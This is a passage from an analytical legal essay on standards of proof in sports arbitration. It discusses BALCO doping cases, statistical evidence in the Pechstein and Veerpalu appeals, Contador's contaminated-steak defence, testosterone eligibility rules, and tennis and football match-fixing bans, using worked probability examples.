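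The same oddity occurs outside sport, since a court that finds a fact proved usually stops discounting for the chance that it is false. The presumption is also practical, because without it the organisation would have to prove every routine step of every analysis. Still, no single percentage describes how sure a panel must be before it bans someone after a positive test, because the answer depends on where the doubt lies.

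The Code applies the same scheme to certain departures outside the laboratory, such as errors in collecting a sample or failure to tell the athlete when its second half, the B sample, will be opened. The organisation could prove that a failure to notify the athlete was harmless by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and saw nothing irregular. Other departures, such as breaking the rules on data protection or education, are no defence. Calling a departure "fundamental" does not help an athlete unless she can show that it could reasonably have caused the result.

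Article 3.2.4 indirectly allows another standard of proof. If a court or professional tribunal has established facts against an athlete and no appeal is pending, those facts are "irrebuttable evidence" in the doping case unless the athlete proves that the decision violated natural justice. This rule applies whatever standard of proof the court used. An Australian civil court might find, on the balance of probabilities, that a runner had bought a prohibited drug. A doping panel would then have to accept that the runner bought it, even if the same evidence would not have comfortably satisfied the panel. The panel would still have to decide whether the purchase proved the alleged violation.

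Under Article 3.2.5, if an athlete refuses to appear at the hearing and answer questions after a request made in reasonable time, the panel may draw an adverse inference, meaning that it may count the refusal as evidence against her. The burden and standard of proof do not change. How much the refusal adds depends on how often innocent athletes would refuse too. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of guilty athletes and 20 per cent of innocent ones would refuse. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which is enough to move a panel from even odds to a 75 per cent probability of guilt. If half of innocent athletes would refuse, perhaps because prosecutors are investigating the same events, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the refusal adds very little. Prosecutors were conducting such an investigation in the largest doping scandal of the Code's first years.

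### Michelle Collins's emails

The Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO) in California supplied athletes with drugs that were difficult or impossible to detect with routine tests. Its best-known product was tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid that users called "the Clear" and took as drops under the tongue. Laboratories could not identify it until a coach gave a sample to the United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) in 2003. BALCO also supplied "the Cream", which combined testosterone with another hormone, epitestosterone, to keep the ratio between the two within the range that testers accepted. A third product was erythropoietin (EPO), which increases the number of red blood cells.

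About two dozen federal agents searched BALCO's offices in September 2003. Its president, Victor Conte, named fifteen track and field athletes as clients. The United States Senate received the seized documents and passed them to USADA, which charged several athletes who had never failed a test.

Michelle Collins, the 2003 world indoor champion at 200 metres, was the first of them to have a hearing. USADA charged her after the IAAF had adopted the Code, but for alleged doping before then, so her arbitrators had to decide which standard of proof applied. The IAAF's new rules covered only violations committed on or after 1 March 2004, so the arbitrators applied the old rules, which required USADA to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt.

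The parties agreed on much of the evidence. Collins accepted that the BALCO documents were authentic, including courier labels for parcels to her and papers from a folder with her name on it. She had sent Conte a cheque for $480. She did not dispute that the emails in the file came from her account, or that more than three dozen blood and urine tests were accurate. According to the arbitrators, she admitted in the emails to using some of the prohibited substances. None of the test results was positive on its own, but USADA's experts testified that together they showed a pattern of doping.

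Collins did not testify, citing her constitutional right not to incriminate herself. She had announced an expert witness but called no one, although her lawyer cross-examined USADA's four witnesses. USADA asked the arbitrators to draw an adverse inference from her silence, and cited American cases in which disciplinary bodies had held silence against lawyers and doctors. The arbitrators decided they could draw one but did not need to. Collins had offered no innocent explanation of her emails, so they gave the emails their ordinary meaning.

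The arbitrators found the charge against Collins proved beyond reasonable doubt and banned her for eight years. Eurosport's *Collins gets 8-year ban* (2004) reported that the finding covered EPO, the Cream and THG, and that she was the first athlete in the scandal to be banned without a positive test or an admission of drug use. Collins appealed to CAS but withdrew the appeal in 2005, when she accepted a four-year suspension from USADA.

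Collins's case shows that an organisation can meet the criminal standard without a positive test. It is less useful as a guide to cases in which the athlete disputes the evidence, because Collins had conceded so much of it.

### Kelli White's testimony

The next two athletes were Tim Montgomery, a former world record holder at 100 metres, and Chryste Gaines, an Olympic medallist. The same three CAS arbitrators heard both cases, and Yves Fortier presided, as he had in Smith de Bruin's appeal. Both awards are dated 13 December 2005 and were published with initials in place of the athletes' names.

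Montgomery and Gaines argued for proof beyond reasonable doubt, on the same ground that had succeeded for Collins. USADA answered that the IAAF's new rules applied to any charge brought after March 2004. In a preliminary decision of 4 March 2005, the panel declined to choose between the standards, writing that the charges were so grave that it made "little, if indeed any, difference" which one applied.

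The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *USADA v. M. & IAAF* (2005) lists seven kinds of evidence against Montgomery. They included a Mexican laboratory's blood results, which allegedly showed his testosterone doubling in a day, and a table of 56 urine tests from 1999 to 2004. USADA also relied on BALCO's files, Conte's statements and newspaper reports of Montgomery's secret grand jury testimony. The panel left nearly all of this aside and decided the case on the testimony of one witness, Kelli White, a sprinter who had admitted using BALCO's drugs and accepted a two-year ban.

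White described a conversation with Montgomery at a meeting in Portugal in March 2001. He had asked her whether the Clear made her calves tight, and she had said yes. He then phoned someone, probably Conte, and reported that "it makes her calves tight too". White had no doubt which substance they were discussing.

Her evidence against Gaines, her former training partner, was more direct. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *USADA v. G* (2005), she described a telephone call they had after Gaines appeared before the grand jury. Gaines said the questioners had asked whether she had used the Clear, and that she had said yes, but that she had stopped because it made her gain weight.

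Neither athlete testified. The panel told Montgomery after his hearing that it had the power to draw an adverse inference, and gave him time to reconsider. Gaines's lawyers had already turned down an offer of an "early warning" if the evidence began to look bad for her. One of them said "shame on us" if calling her could have prevented comfortable satisfaction and they had not done it. The panel drew no adverse inference in either case. It found White wholly credible, noted that nobody had contradicted her account of the conversations, and said that it had "no doubt" and was "more than comfortably satisfied". Each athlete received a two-year ban.

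Montgomery's lawyer, Howard Jacobs, complained afterwards that the whole decision rested on a supposed admission that was not really one, according to Reuters' *Montgomery latest culprit of BALCO scandal* (2005). He had a point about the wording, because the exchange about tight calves is incriminating only if both speakers meant the Clear and Montgomery was speaking from his own experience. White also had some reason to please USADA, which she had promised to help. But only Montgomery could have offered another account of the conversation, and he did not. Outside evidence also supports the result. According to The Independent's *Athletics*, Montgomery had told the grand jury in 2003 that Conte supplied him with illegal substances over eight months. USADA could not use that testimony, and the panel did not rely on the press reports of it.

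Under the old rules, admitting to the use of a prohibited substance was itself an offence, and the panel found both athletes guilty of it. The panel therefore needed to be sure only that they had made the admissions. Under the Code, an admission is a means of proving use, so a panel must also be satisfied that the admission was true. This is usually easy to establish, since few athletes falsely tell a friend that they have doped.

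The IAAF called the awards a landmark because they confirmed that organisations could prove doping in many ways without a positive test. McLaren was disappointed because sports lawyers had hoped to learn how much circumstantial evidence is enough, and White's testimony let the panel avoid the question.

### A bucket of syringes and three identical samples

Two other cases did depend on circumstantial evidence. In December 2003, cleaners at an Australian Institute of Sport residence in Adelaide found a makeshift bucket for used needles in a room that the cyclist Mark French had occupied. Some of the vials in it had held Testicomp, a supplement whose label listed a banned corticosteroid. Others contained equine growth hormone, according to Cyclingnews' *Witch hunting in the 21st century, part 2*. A first hearing found that French had used and trafficked in prohibited substances and banned him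 for two years. The Australian Olympic Committee then barred him from the Olympics for life.

CAS cleared French in 2005. He admitted using Testicomp, but Stevenson, in *Mark French cleared*, reports that the panel saw no scientific evidence that it contained anything prohibited, and the label was not enough to prove that it did. The hormone was prohibited, so the question was whether French had used it. McLaren quotes the panel as saying that nobody had seen him use it and that he had always denied doing so. That cannot have been decisive by itself, because nobody saw Smith de Bruin tamper with her sample either, and she also denied it.

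The handling of the bucket did more damage to the charge. The panel found many gaps in the evidence about who had handled it, who had access to it and how it was stored, so material from one item could have contaminated another. Traces of hormone were likely to turn up in the bucket if French had injected himself, but also if someone else had used the bucket or handled its contents carelessly. The panel called the state of the evidence "totally insufficient". Eurosport's *French's ban overturned* reported that the Olympic committee lifted its ban as a result.

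Galabin Boevski, a Bulgarian weightlifter, lost his appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in *B. v. International Weightlifting Federation (IWF)* (2004). Testers had collected urine from three Bulgarian lifters out of competition, and the laboratory found that the three samples were identical. DNA analysis showed that the urine came from none of the three men, so somebody had plainly substituted it. Boevski claimed that he was the victim of a conspiracy and that the urine must have been switched after he closed the bottles.

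The identical samples did not rule out that claim, because a conspirator who replaced all three from one supply of urine would also have left them identical. The panel relied on motive and opportunity to connect Boevski with the substitution. A control officer had watched him urinate but had not checked him for a hidden device. The apartment was overcrowded, the athletes were not under constant supervision, and any of them could have slipped out of sight. The panel did not accept that anyone could have opened the sealed containers undetected, and Boevski had no evidence of who might have done so. The panel was comfortably satisfied that he had manipulated the sample himself or agreed to the manipulation, although it never established who did it or how.

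Careless procedure helped French because it meant that other people could have put the hormone where the cleaners found it. It hurt Boevski because it gave the athletes a chance to cheat before the bottles were sealed, and the seals then counted against interference by anyone else. McLaren, who sat on Boevski's panel, concedes that it is "well-nigh impossible" for an athlete to gather evidence against a particular saboteur. A panel should therefore be wary of treating the lack of a named suspect as proof that there was no saboteur. It should give more weight to the evidence about the containers, which bears on whether anyone could have carried out the sabotage.

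The weightlifting rules did not specify a standard of proof, so the panel took one from Swiss law, which the parties had chosen. The Swiss Supreme Court requires a tribunal to be convinced of a fact on objective criteria, but not to be absolutely certain. A tribunal can find a fact proven if it has no serious doubts, or if any remaining doubts appear slight. The panel considered this standard close to Article 3.1 and consistent with CAS practice.

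As worded, the Swiss formula is stricter than that. A tribunal that thinks an allegation is 75 per cent likely to be true sees a one-in-four chance that it is false, which most people would call a serious doubt. But Schweizer's experiment with Swiss judges and clerks suggests that the formula may be less strict in practice. Boevski's panel did not say how convinced it was.

### Does the choice of standard matter?

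McLaren reprints more of the panel's argument in the Montgomery and Gaines cases than the two awards reproduce. The panel wrote that a more serious allegation requires a higher degree of probability, "or 'comfort'". It explained that serious allegations are generally less likely to be true, so they need stronger evidence to be more probable than not.

The explanation does not support the conclusion it accompanies, because lower prior odds are a reason to ask for better evidence, but not to raise the standard of proof. Under the Code, a probability just above one half is also never enough. The premise was weak on the facts, since doping by an athlete whom Conte had named as a client was a grave allegation but hardly an unlikely one. The Los Angeles Times' *Sprinter Collins Banned Eight Years for Doping* counted Collins as the thirteenth athlete sanctioned over BALCO by the time of the panel's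 preliminary decision.

The panel had a better reason for caution when it observed that a finding could cost an athlete her reputation and career, which may matter to her as much as liberty. The harm of a mistaken finding justifies a higher standard of proof, but not one as high as the criminal standard, because Article 3.1 keeps comfortable satisfaction below that level in all cases. When the panel quoted the article to support its approach, it included the words about exceeding a balance of probability but cut the sentence off before the upper limit. McLaren concluded from the awards that comfortable satisfaction can become indistinguishable from proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the Code rules that out, at least on paper.

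The gap between the two standards is considerable if comfortable satisfaction is about 75 per cent and the criminal standard about 90. If the panel had been 80 per cent sure that Montgomery was talking about his own use of the Clear, it should have banned him under the Code and cleared him under the old athletics rules. Its confidence could easily have been at that level if he had testified and given a plausible account of the conversation. The panel acknowledged that such an account might have affected its view of White's evidence, but it had made its claim about the standards three months before it heard her testify.

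The claim is much more accurate as a description of how these cases turned out. USADA met the criminal standard against Collins and would have met a lower one. The panel had no doubt about Montgomery or Gaines. The evidence against French was so poor that the charge would probably have failed on the balance of probabilities too. Boevski's case is the most likely exception, because a criminal court might have hesitated to convict him without knowing how the switch was made or who made it.

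Five cases are too few to show how often the standard decides the result, and published awards are a poor sample. Anti-doping organisations choose which charges to pursue and presumably avoid those they expect to lose. A higher standard would discourage them from bringing weaker cases, while athletes would be more likely to settle under a lower one. Either effect could be large even if no panel ever said in a published award that the standard made the difference.

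## When the proof is statistical, from 2009

Montgomery and Gaines lost because a witness testified about what they had told her. In other doping cases, the main evidence is a measurement, such as the share of young cells in an athlete's blood. The panel has to decide how often an athlete who had not doped would get the same result.

### Claudia Pechstein's blood values

The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein had five Olympic gold medals and had never failed a doping test when the International Skating Union (ISU) accused her of blood doping in March 2009. The ISU relied on her percentage of reticulocytes, or immature red blood cells, which rises when the body makes more red blood cells, for example in response to EPO. The ISU regarded 0.4 to 2.4 per cent as normal. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2009/A/1912 Claudia Pechstein v/International Skating Union*, Pechstein's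 level was 3.49 per cent the day before a championship in Hamar, Norway, and 3.54 and 3.38 per cent the next day. Eleven days later it was 1.37 per cent.

The ISU's disciplinary commission banned her for two years, and she appealed to CAS. She argued that such a serious accusation required a standard very close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The panel replied that the accusation was exactly as serious as any other blood doping charge, and it applied comfortable satisfaction "without further qualifications".

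The panel first checked that the samples were hers, that nobody had tampered with them and that the machines had measured them properly. It then compared her values with other people's. Experts on both sides largely agreed that values around 3.5 were abnormal by that comparison, and some had never seen them in a healthy person.

Pechstein answered that her values were naturally high, so the panel also compared her Hamar values with her own earlier ones. Her 17 tests before Hamar averaged 2.10 per cent and never exceeded 2.84. According to published research, normal biology and measurement error should change a value by at most about 36 per cent, which gives a ceiling of roughly 2.85. The panel left a value of 3.75 from November 2007 out of this baseline. Including it would raise the ceiling only to about 2.98, so the Hamar values would still be abnormal. But the 2007 value is consistent both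 with doping on two occasions and with values that occasionally rise for some other reason.

Her side suggested several other explanations, including cold, altitude, hard exercise, tight skates, bleeding and an infection. The panel rejected them all. The Hamar rink was indoors and 125 metres above sea level, and the other skaters had raced in the same conditions without showing such values.

The experts did agree on one plausible innocent explanation, an inherited blood disease called hereditary spherocytosis, which affects about 1 person in 2,000 in Europe and North America. A haematologist chosen by Pechstein had examined her and found no sign of it. The ISU's expert, Giuseppe d'Onofrio, conceded a "minuscule possibility" that she had a form without symptoms. The panel concluded that the ISU had met its burden of proof (quoted in Pedal Magazine). On 10 February 2010, the Swiss Federal Tribunal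 refused to set the award aside (von Segesser, 2010, *Federal Tribunal Rejects Pechstein Petition*).

The disease was more likely than its rarity suggests. The ISU had screened about 970 men and 680 women over a decade. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a group that size has a slightly better than even chance of including at least one carrier, and screening picks out people with unusual blood.

The panel needed to compare how many skaters would show such values because of doping with how many would show them because of the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of skaters dope their blood and that a tenth of those show values like Pechstein's when screened. That is 1 skater in 500, against at most 1 in 2,000 with the disease, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of doping, or 80 per cent. If the medical examination would have missed the disease in only one carrier in ten, its negative result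 raises the odds to 40 to 1. On these figures, the case against her depends heavily on how good the examination was. German haematologists later attributed her values to a mild inherited blood disorder, which the examination must have missed if they are right. Pechstein has always denied doping.

Anti-doping bodies have since made such cases routine with the athlete biological passport, which records an athlete's blood values over time. In March 2024 CAS dismissed a passport charge against the Romanian tennis player Simona Halep. The charge rested mainly on a sample from 22 September 2022. The panel considered a private blood test she had taken on 9 September, before an operation, and her announcement that she would not play again that year. Both made the alleged doping less plausible, and the panel was not comfortably satisfied that it had happened. An athlete who has stopped competing for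 the season has less reason to dope, so the prior odds of doping are lower. Halep still received a nine-month ban over a separate positive test.

### From an error rate to a probability

A test's specificity is the share of clean samples that it correctly reports as negative. If the specificity is 99.99 per cent, 1 clean sample in 10,000 produces a false positive. The panel needs to know what proportion of athletes who test positive are clean. Specificity doesn't measure this, because it is a proportion of clean athletes, so a positive result does not mean that the athlete is 99.99 per cent likely to have doped.

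The answer also depends on how common doping is and on the test's sensitivity, the share of dopers' samples that it flags. The table assumes 100,000 samples, 1 per cent of them from dopers, and a sensitivity of 20 per cent.

| | False positive rate of 1 in 10,000 | False positive rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from dopers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 200 | 200 |
| Samples from clean athletes | 99,000 | 99,000 |
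| False positives | about 10 | 99 |
| Chance that a positive is true | 95% | 67% |

A laboratory could describe the second test as 99.9 per cent specific, yet a third of its positives would be false. If comfortable satisfaction means a probability of about 75 per cent, a positive from the first test is enough on its own to meet the standard, but one from the second is not.

The rate of doping matters as much as the error rate. If only 0.1 per cent of the samples came from dopers, the chance that a positive result was true would fall to 67 per cent for the first test and 17 per cent for the second. If 10 per cent did, the chance would be more than 95 per cent for both tests. Nobody knows the true rate precisely. It varies by sport and by whether athletes were chosen at random or because testers already suspected them.

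The calculation also treats all positives alike. A result far above the limit is usually stronger evidence than one just above it, because fewer clean athletes would produce it. A panel that knows only that the athlete tested positive therefore lacks useful information.

### Andrus Veerpalu and the growth hormone test

On 29 January 2011 a WADA officer took blood from Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals. A laboratory in Cologne reported artificial growth hormone in the sample, and the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years. He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* sets out in unusual detail what a statistical case has to prove.

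Growth hormone is hard to test for because everyone produces it. The body releases it in about ten pulses a day, and its concentration in the blood can vary 500-fold between a pulse and a quiet period, so a high concentration does not prove doping. But natural growth hormone is a mixture of several molecular forms (isoforms), and injections of the artificial hormone increase the share of one of them. The laboratory measures that form with one set of antibodies and a broader range of natural forms with another, then divides the first result by the second. The test relies on this ratio staying fairly stable in a clean athlete even when the total concentration changes.

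Laboratories use two kits with different antibodies. Each kit has its own decision limit, and a violation requires the A and B samples to exceed the limits on both kits, as Veerpalu's did.

| | Kit 1 (limit 1.81) | Kit 2 (limit 1.68) |
|---|---|---|
| A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |

The parties disputed whether the lowest result should have been 1.96 instead of 2.00, but either figure was above the limit.

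Veerpalu challenged almost every part of the process, including the transport of the samples, the laboratory's accreditation and the "for research only" label on the kits. The panel rejected all these arguments. It found that FIS had proved the test itself reliable, but FIS also had to prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that WADA had set the limits correctly.

WADA wanted limits that only 1 clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed. It began in 2009 with 300 samples from the World Championships in athletics and the German anti-doping agency. Many contained too little hormone to use, and WADA could not combine the data from African and Caucasian athletes because the African group tended to have higher ratios. It calculated limits for each group and adopted the higher ones to protect clean athletes. The published limits therefore came from 45 African men for Kit 1 and 48 for Kit 2.

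With so few samples, WADA could not observe the value that only 1 athlete in 10,000 exceeds, so it fitted a curve to the results and calculated the value from the curve's upper tail. The calculation can be wrong if the sample doesn't represent clean athletes well or if the curve has the wrong shape. Two curves can match 45 ordinary results about equally well and still give very different values for the rarest ones.

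A rough calculation suggests that even if WADA chose the right type of curve, random variation in a sample of 45 could leave the real false positive rate for one kit anywhere between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 300,000. WADA reduces the risk of a false positive by using the higher limits and requiring an athlete's results to exceed both. But the two kits test the same blood, so a clean athlete with an unusual ratio on one may well have an unusual ratio on the other.

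WADA later checked the limits against more samples. The table gives the number of usable samples from men.

| Study | Kit 1 | Kit 2 | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial study, 2009 | 109 Caucasian, 45 African | 117 Caucasian, 48 African | Lognormal |
| First check, 2009–10, combined with the initial study | 801 | 142 | Gamma |
| Second check, 2010–11 | 1,297 | 352 | Gamma |

The lognormal and gamma curves both rise to a peak and then tail off towards high values, but the lognormal curve generally has the longer tail. WADA used the lognormal curve in the initial study because it gave the higher limits. WADA switched to the gamma curve when the lognormal curve did not fit the later data. FIS said that the second check produced limits below the published ones, which suggested that the published limits were cautious.

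The panel found three faults in this work. WADA had left out some samples without adequately documenting why. It excluded seven from the second check because they were suspicious, showed signs of artificial hormone or had arrived in critical condition. The study is meant to describe clean athletes, so leaving out dopers is sensible. But if WADA also removed clean athletes with naturally high ratios, it made high values look rarer than they are and set the limits too low. A high value alone doesn't show whether an athlete doped, so the panel wanted a reason other than the value itself for every exclusion.

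The panel also found the samples too small, especially for Kit 2, for which WADA had 142 usable results from men when it published the limits in June 2010. The panel was unwilling to treat the 352 samples in the later check as confirmation, because WADA had switched away from the lognormal curve between the studies, and keeping it would apparently have produced significantly higher limits. It did not say that 352 samples would always be too few.

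The third fault was how FIS explained the curves. WADA's scientist Osquel Barroso had said in a witness statement that WADA used the lognormal curve to calculate the limits, and another expert told the hearing that the larger sample sets also fitted it. FIS disclosed the switch to the gamma curve only in December 2012, six months after the hearing, in reply to the panel's second round of questions. The panel did not think anyone had tried to mislead it. But FIS had produced no evidence of peer review, so only FIS and WADA knew how WADA had made the calculations.

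On 25 March 2013 the panel overturned the ban. It said that many factors tended to indicate that Veerpalu had taken growth hormone, and that the limits might well prove correct. But it could not rule out that the B sample would have been negative on Kit 2 if WADA had calculated the limit properly. The panel may have thought the allegation probable and still found that this was not enough, as the judge in the Briginshaw divorce did on Justice Rich's reading.

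FIS's best evidence for the limits came from their use in practice. More than 10,000 tests had produced 12 positives, and FIS considered at least eight genuine because four athletes had admitted using growth hormone, one had a medical exemption and three had accepted the result without protest. Veerpalu replied that some athletes may have confessed to shorten their bans, or lacked the money to fight. If the eight were genuine and the other four false, the false positive rate was about 4 in 10,000 and only two thirds of the positives were genuine. If only one was false, as WADA's claimed rate would predict, 92 per cent were genuine. A very high error rate was therefore unlikely, but it was still unclear whether a positive test alone should comfortably satisfy a panel. To show directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, WADA would have had to test about 30,000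 clean samples without a false positive.

The panel had to examine the limits because the rules required all four results to be positive, and no one can apply that rule without a reliable limit for each. Critics could reply that three of Veerpalu's four results were at least 44 per cent above the limits, and it seems unlikely that many clean athletes would produce that combination. But deciding the case on a general impression of the numbers would have removed a protection on which athletes were entitled to rely. A better criticism is that FIS could have asked how likely Veerpalu's actual ratios were under each plausible curve. If they had been very rare even under the curve most favourable to him, the choice between curves would have mattered much less.

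### Does a presumption of validity answer the objection?

FasterSkier reported, wrongly as it turned out, that the ruling effectively made it impossible to prosecute other cases with the same test and limits. The next athlete to rely on the ruling was Patrick Sinkewitz, a German cyclist who had also tested positive for growth hormone. A German tribunal had cleared him, and the national anti-doping agency complained that the tribunal had not explained why his values were so high, according to Cyclingnews' *Sinkewitz cleared of HGH doping charges*.

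CAS reversed that decision in 2014 and banned Sinkewitz. The ban was for eight years because this was his second violation. *Eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz* reports that the panel treated him differently from Veerpalu because his was not a "borderline situation" in which uncertainty might benefit the athlete. In the panel's view, the earlier award had also not undermined the limits as such. Treating the two cases differently makes statistical sense. If a sound limit could lie anywhere between 1.6 and 2.1, for example, a ratio of 2.0 might fall below it, but a ratio of 3.0 would be above it.

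The Asser International Sports Law Blog describes how a Finnish disciplinary body postponed the Finnish skier Juha Lallukka's growth hormone case, at his request, until CAS had decided Veerpalu's. The disciplinary body then cleared him, largely because of that award. WADA appealed, and CAS banned him for two years.

Since 2015 the Code has contained a presumption of scientific validity that makes such challenges harder. It now covers testing methods and decision limits that WADA has approved after consulting the relevant scientists, or that have been peer reviewed. An athlete who wants to challenge the presumption must first notify WADA, which may join the case, and must then rebut it on the balance of probabilities. If WADA asks, a CAS panel must appoint a scientific expert.

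This makes sense because FIS had to defend calculations that it had not made, and another federation might have defended the same limits better or worse. The same limit could then be upheld in skiing and rejected in cycling only because one federation had hired a better statistician. Outside review before anyone applied the limits would also have helped with two of the faults in Veerpalu's case, since competent reviewers would probably have asked about the excluded samples and the change of curve.

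But the presumption does not make the sample larger or the curve more accurate. Veerpalu won because FIS could not show that the limits were right. Under the presumption, he would have had to show that they were probably wrong, which the panel expressly declined to find. Suppose comfortable satisfaction requires 75 per cent confidence, and a panel thinks a limit is 60 per cent likely to be sound. The federation would lose under the earlier rule, but the athlete would lose under the presumption on the same evidence.

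The presumption is therefore only as reliable as the review behind it. A panel has good grounds to rely on the work of independent statisticians if they have seen the raw data and the reasons for every exclusion. But if WADA has merely consulted some experts, the athlete has to prove an error in a study whose data WADA holds. Requiring WADA to disclose the data whenever an athlete makes a serious challenge would remove much of this unfairness.

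Even if a limit is sound and has an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that rate alone does not establish how likely a particular athlete is to have doped. That probability also depends on how common doping is. The Code's strict liability makes this base-rate problem less visible, because a panel does not usually estimate how common doping was before it acts on a positive result.

### Contador and the contaminated steak

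In other cases the parties accept the measurement but dispute its cause. The Spanish cyclist Alberto Contador won the 2010 Tour de France, but a sample from one of its rest days contained 50 picograms per millilitre of clenbuterol, a prohibited drug that builds muscle. Thompson (2015), in *Not proven?*, notes that this concentration was about 400 times lower than some other accredited laboratories could detect. Any amount of clenbuterol counted as a violation, so the sample proved the charge. To avoid or shorten the two-year ban, Contador had to show on the balance of probabilities how the drug had entered his body, and then that he was not at fault or not significantly at fault.

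Contador attributed his positive test to a contaminated steak. He had no direct evidence, because the steak no longer existed and nobody had tested his teammates to see whether it had affected them too. WADA and the International Cycling Union suggested a transfusion of contaminated blood or, alternatively, a contaminated food supplement. The CAS panel was not convinced by the steak or transfusion explanations. In 2012 it found the supplement the most likely source and imposed the full two-year ban.

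The most likely explanation can still have a probability below 50 per cent. Suppose a panel gives the supplement a probability of 45 per cent, the steak 35 and the transfusion 20. The supplement is the most likely source, but it probably wasn't the actual source. Contador loses because he had to prove that the steak was the source, while the other side did not have to prove that it was the supplement. If the probabilities for the steak and the supplement were reversed, the steak would be the most likely source, but he would still fall short of 50 per cent.

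According to Thompson, the panel required Contador to show that his explanation was more likely than not and also more likely than the alternatives. The second requirement is logically redundant if only one explanation can be true, because an explanation with a probability above one half is more likely than any other. Thompson's point is that, in practice, an athlete who has to answer two more theories needs more experts and money, and has less time to support his own account.

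On the other hand, a panel that ignored the alternatives could easily overestimate the probability that contaminated steak caused the positive test, because an explanation can seem persuasive simply when nobody has offered another. The panel had asked the anti-doping bodies to help clarify the facts because Contador faced the difficulty of proving a negative, and their theories were part of that help. Thompson reports that other commentators thought this request was too generous to Contador.

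The burden of proof mattered more here than the arithmetic. Because of the positive test, WADA did not have to prove the transfusion to the panel's comfortable satisfaction. It would have lost if it had, since the panel did not even think a transfusion was the most likely explanation.

### Proving where a line belongs

A decision limit for growth hormone is meant to match a fact, the value that 1 clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed. When the athletics federation, the IAAF, set testosterone limits for women, science could help to show whether natural testosterone improves performance, and by how much, but the IAAF also had to judge how large an advantage was unfair.

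In 2014 the Indian sprinter Dutee Chand learned that she could not compete because her natural testosterone was too high. The IAAF's rules at the time restricted women with more than 10 nanomoles per litre. Lin (2019), in *Problems of Proof for the Ban on Female Athletes*, reports that CAS suspended those rules in July 2015 because the IAAF had not produced enough evidence that the difference in testosterone led to unfair results.

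In 2018 the IAAF set a new testosterone limit of 5 nanomoles per litre for women with particular differences of sexual development in certain track events. Those above the limit had to lower their testosterone through treatment or stay out of those women's races. Caster Semenya, the South African Olympic champion, challenged the rules. In May 2019 CAS found them discriminatory, but a majority of the panel considered the discrimination a necessary, reasonable and proportionate way to secure fair competition, and dismissed her case.

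Lin argues that CAS should have required the IAAF to justify its rules to comfortable satisfaction, not on the balance of probabilities. CAS could have done so, because its procedural code often lacks rules on evidence and panels then set their own. Lin's main reasons are that the athletes' careers were at stake and that they had far fewer resources than the federation.

The comparison with doping supports Lin. An anti-doping body needs more than a balance of probabilities to suspend one athlete for two years, but a federation can use that weaker standard to exclude a whole group, possibly permanently, even though these athletes have broken no rule. But Lin's argument from the stakes is not decisive, because wrongly refusing to uphold the limit would harm the other women in the races.

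A stricter standard would affect some parts of the dispute more than others. A panel can ask for stronger proof that testosterone at a given level improves times over 400 metres. But if the benefit grows gradually, no study will show that fairness ends at 5 nanomoles rather than 6. The choice of number then has to rest on whether the rule is proportionate, including how many women it excludes and what treatment it requires of them. In practice the two parts are hard to separate, because a panel cannot weigh an advantage against those burdens without some idea of its size.

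Lin also proposes that panels assess scientific evidence with a list of factors, following the American *Daubert* standard for expert testimony. The panel in Veerpalu's case in effect used such factors when it asked about peer review, sample size and how awkward data were handled. Those questions would be just as useful when a federation defends a rule, because a court that defers to the federation's experts on the science has little left to review.

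The Swiss Federal Supreme Court later upheld the award against Semenya. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Swiss court had not reviewed her case rigorously enough, but did not decide whether the testosterone limit was justified.

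## Match-fixing, team doping and the Sochi appeals, 2009 to 2022

The Code sets a standard of proof for doping but not for other offences. When a federation accuses a player of fixing a match, the standard depends on the sport's own rules, and CAS panels have applied different standards in tennis and football.

### Life bans on a lower standard

In 2011 the governing bodies of professional tennis banned the Austrian player Daniel Köllerer for life and fined him $100,000 for attempted match-fixing. Their rules required proof only on the balance of probabilities, a standard Köllerer challenged before the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). According to the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), the panel rejected his argument and found the attempts proved. It saw no universal standard of proof for match-fixing, and said that consistency between sports might be desirable, but that without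 a common rulebook each federation could choose its own standard. In *2011/A/2490* (2012), CAS lifted the fine but upheld the ban.

The Serbian player David Savic lost a similar case that September. A fellow professional, X., said that someone using Savic's name had telephoned his hotel room and then offered him $30,000 on Skype to lose the first set of a match. X. recognised the voice. He later received a text from Savic's number asking the "same question" as two weeks before, and showed it to an investigator. Savic denied everything, and his telephone bill showed no calls to X. or the hotel. The panel in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2621 David Savic v. Professional Tennis Integrity Officers (PTIOs)* (2012) applied the tennis standard, and would have departed from it only if national law required another or if applying it was incompatible with public policy. The panel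 upheld the life ban but considered an additional fine inappropriate.

A tennis player could therefore be banned for life on evidence that barely made his guilt more likely than not, while an athlete facing a two-year doping ban was protected by a higher standard. The panels applied the lower standard in tennis because the players had accepted the sport's rules, which specified it. The harm to the accused cannot justify the difference, because a life ban is worse than a two-year ban. A lower standard would make sense if a missed match-fixer did much more harm than a missed doper.

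In football, a Court of Arbitration for Sport panel brought the standard of proof for match-fixing into line with doping cases in *CAS 2010/A/2172 O. v. Union des Associations Européennes de Football (UEFA)* (2011), which concerned a referee. Michael Beloff, who had also sat in Savic's case, presided. An earlier panel, in a case against the Macedonian club FK Pobeda, had given two reasons for using this standard, which later panels repeated. Fighting corruption in sport was of "paramount importance", and sports bodies had much weaker investigative powers than national authorities.

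### What concealment and weak powers justify

A football federation cannot tap a suspect's telephone, as the police may be able to, and it very rarely has direct evidence of a fix, according to a case summary published by Football Legal. The summary concludes that comfortable satisfaction should therefore be the standard of proof for match-fixing.

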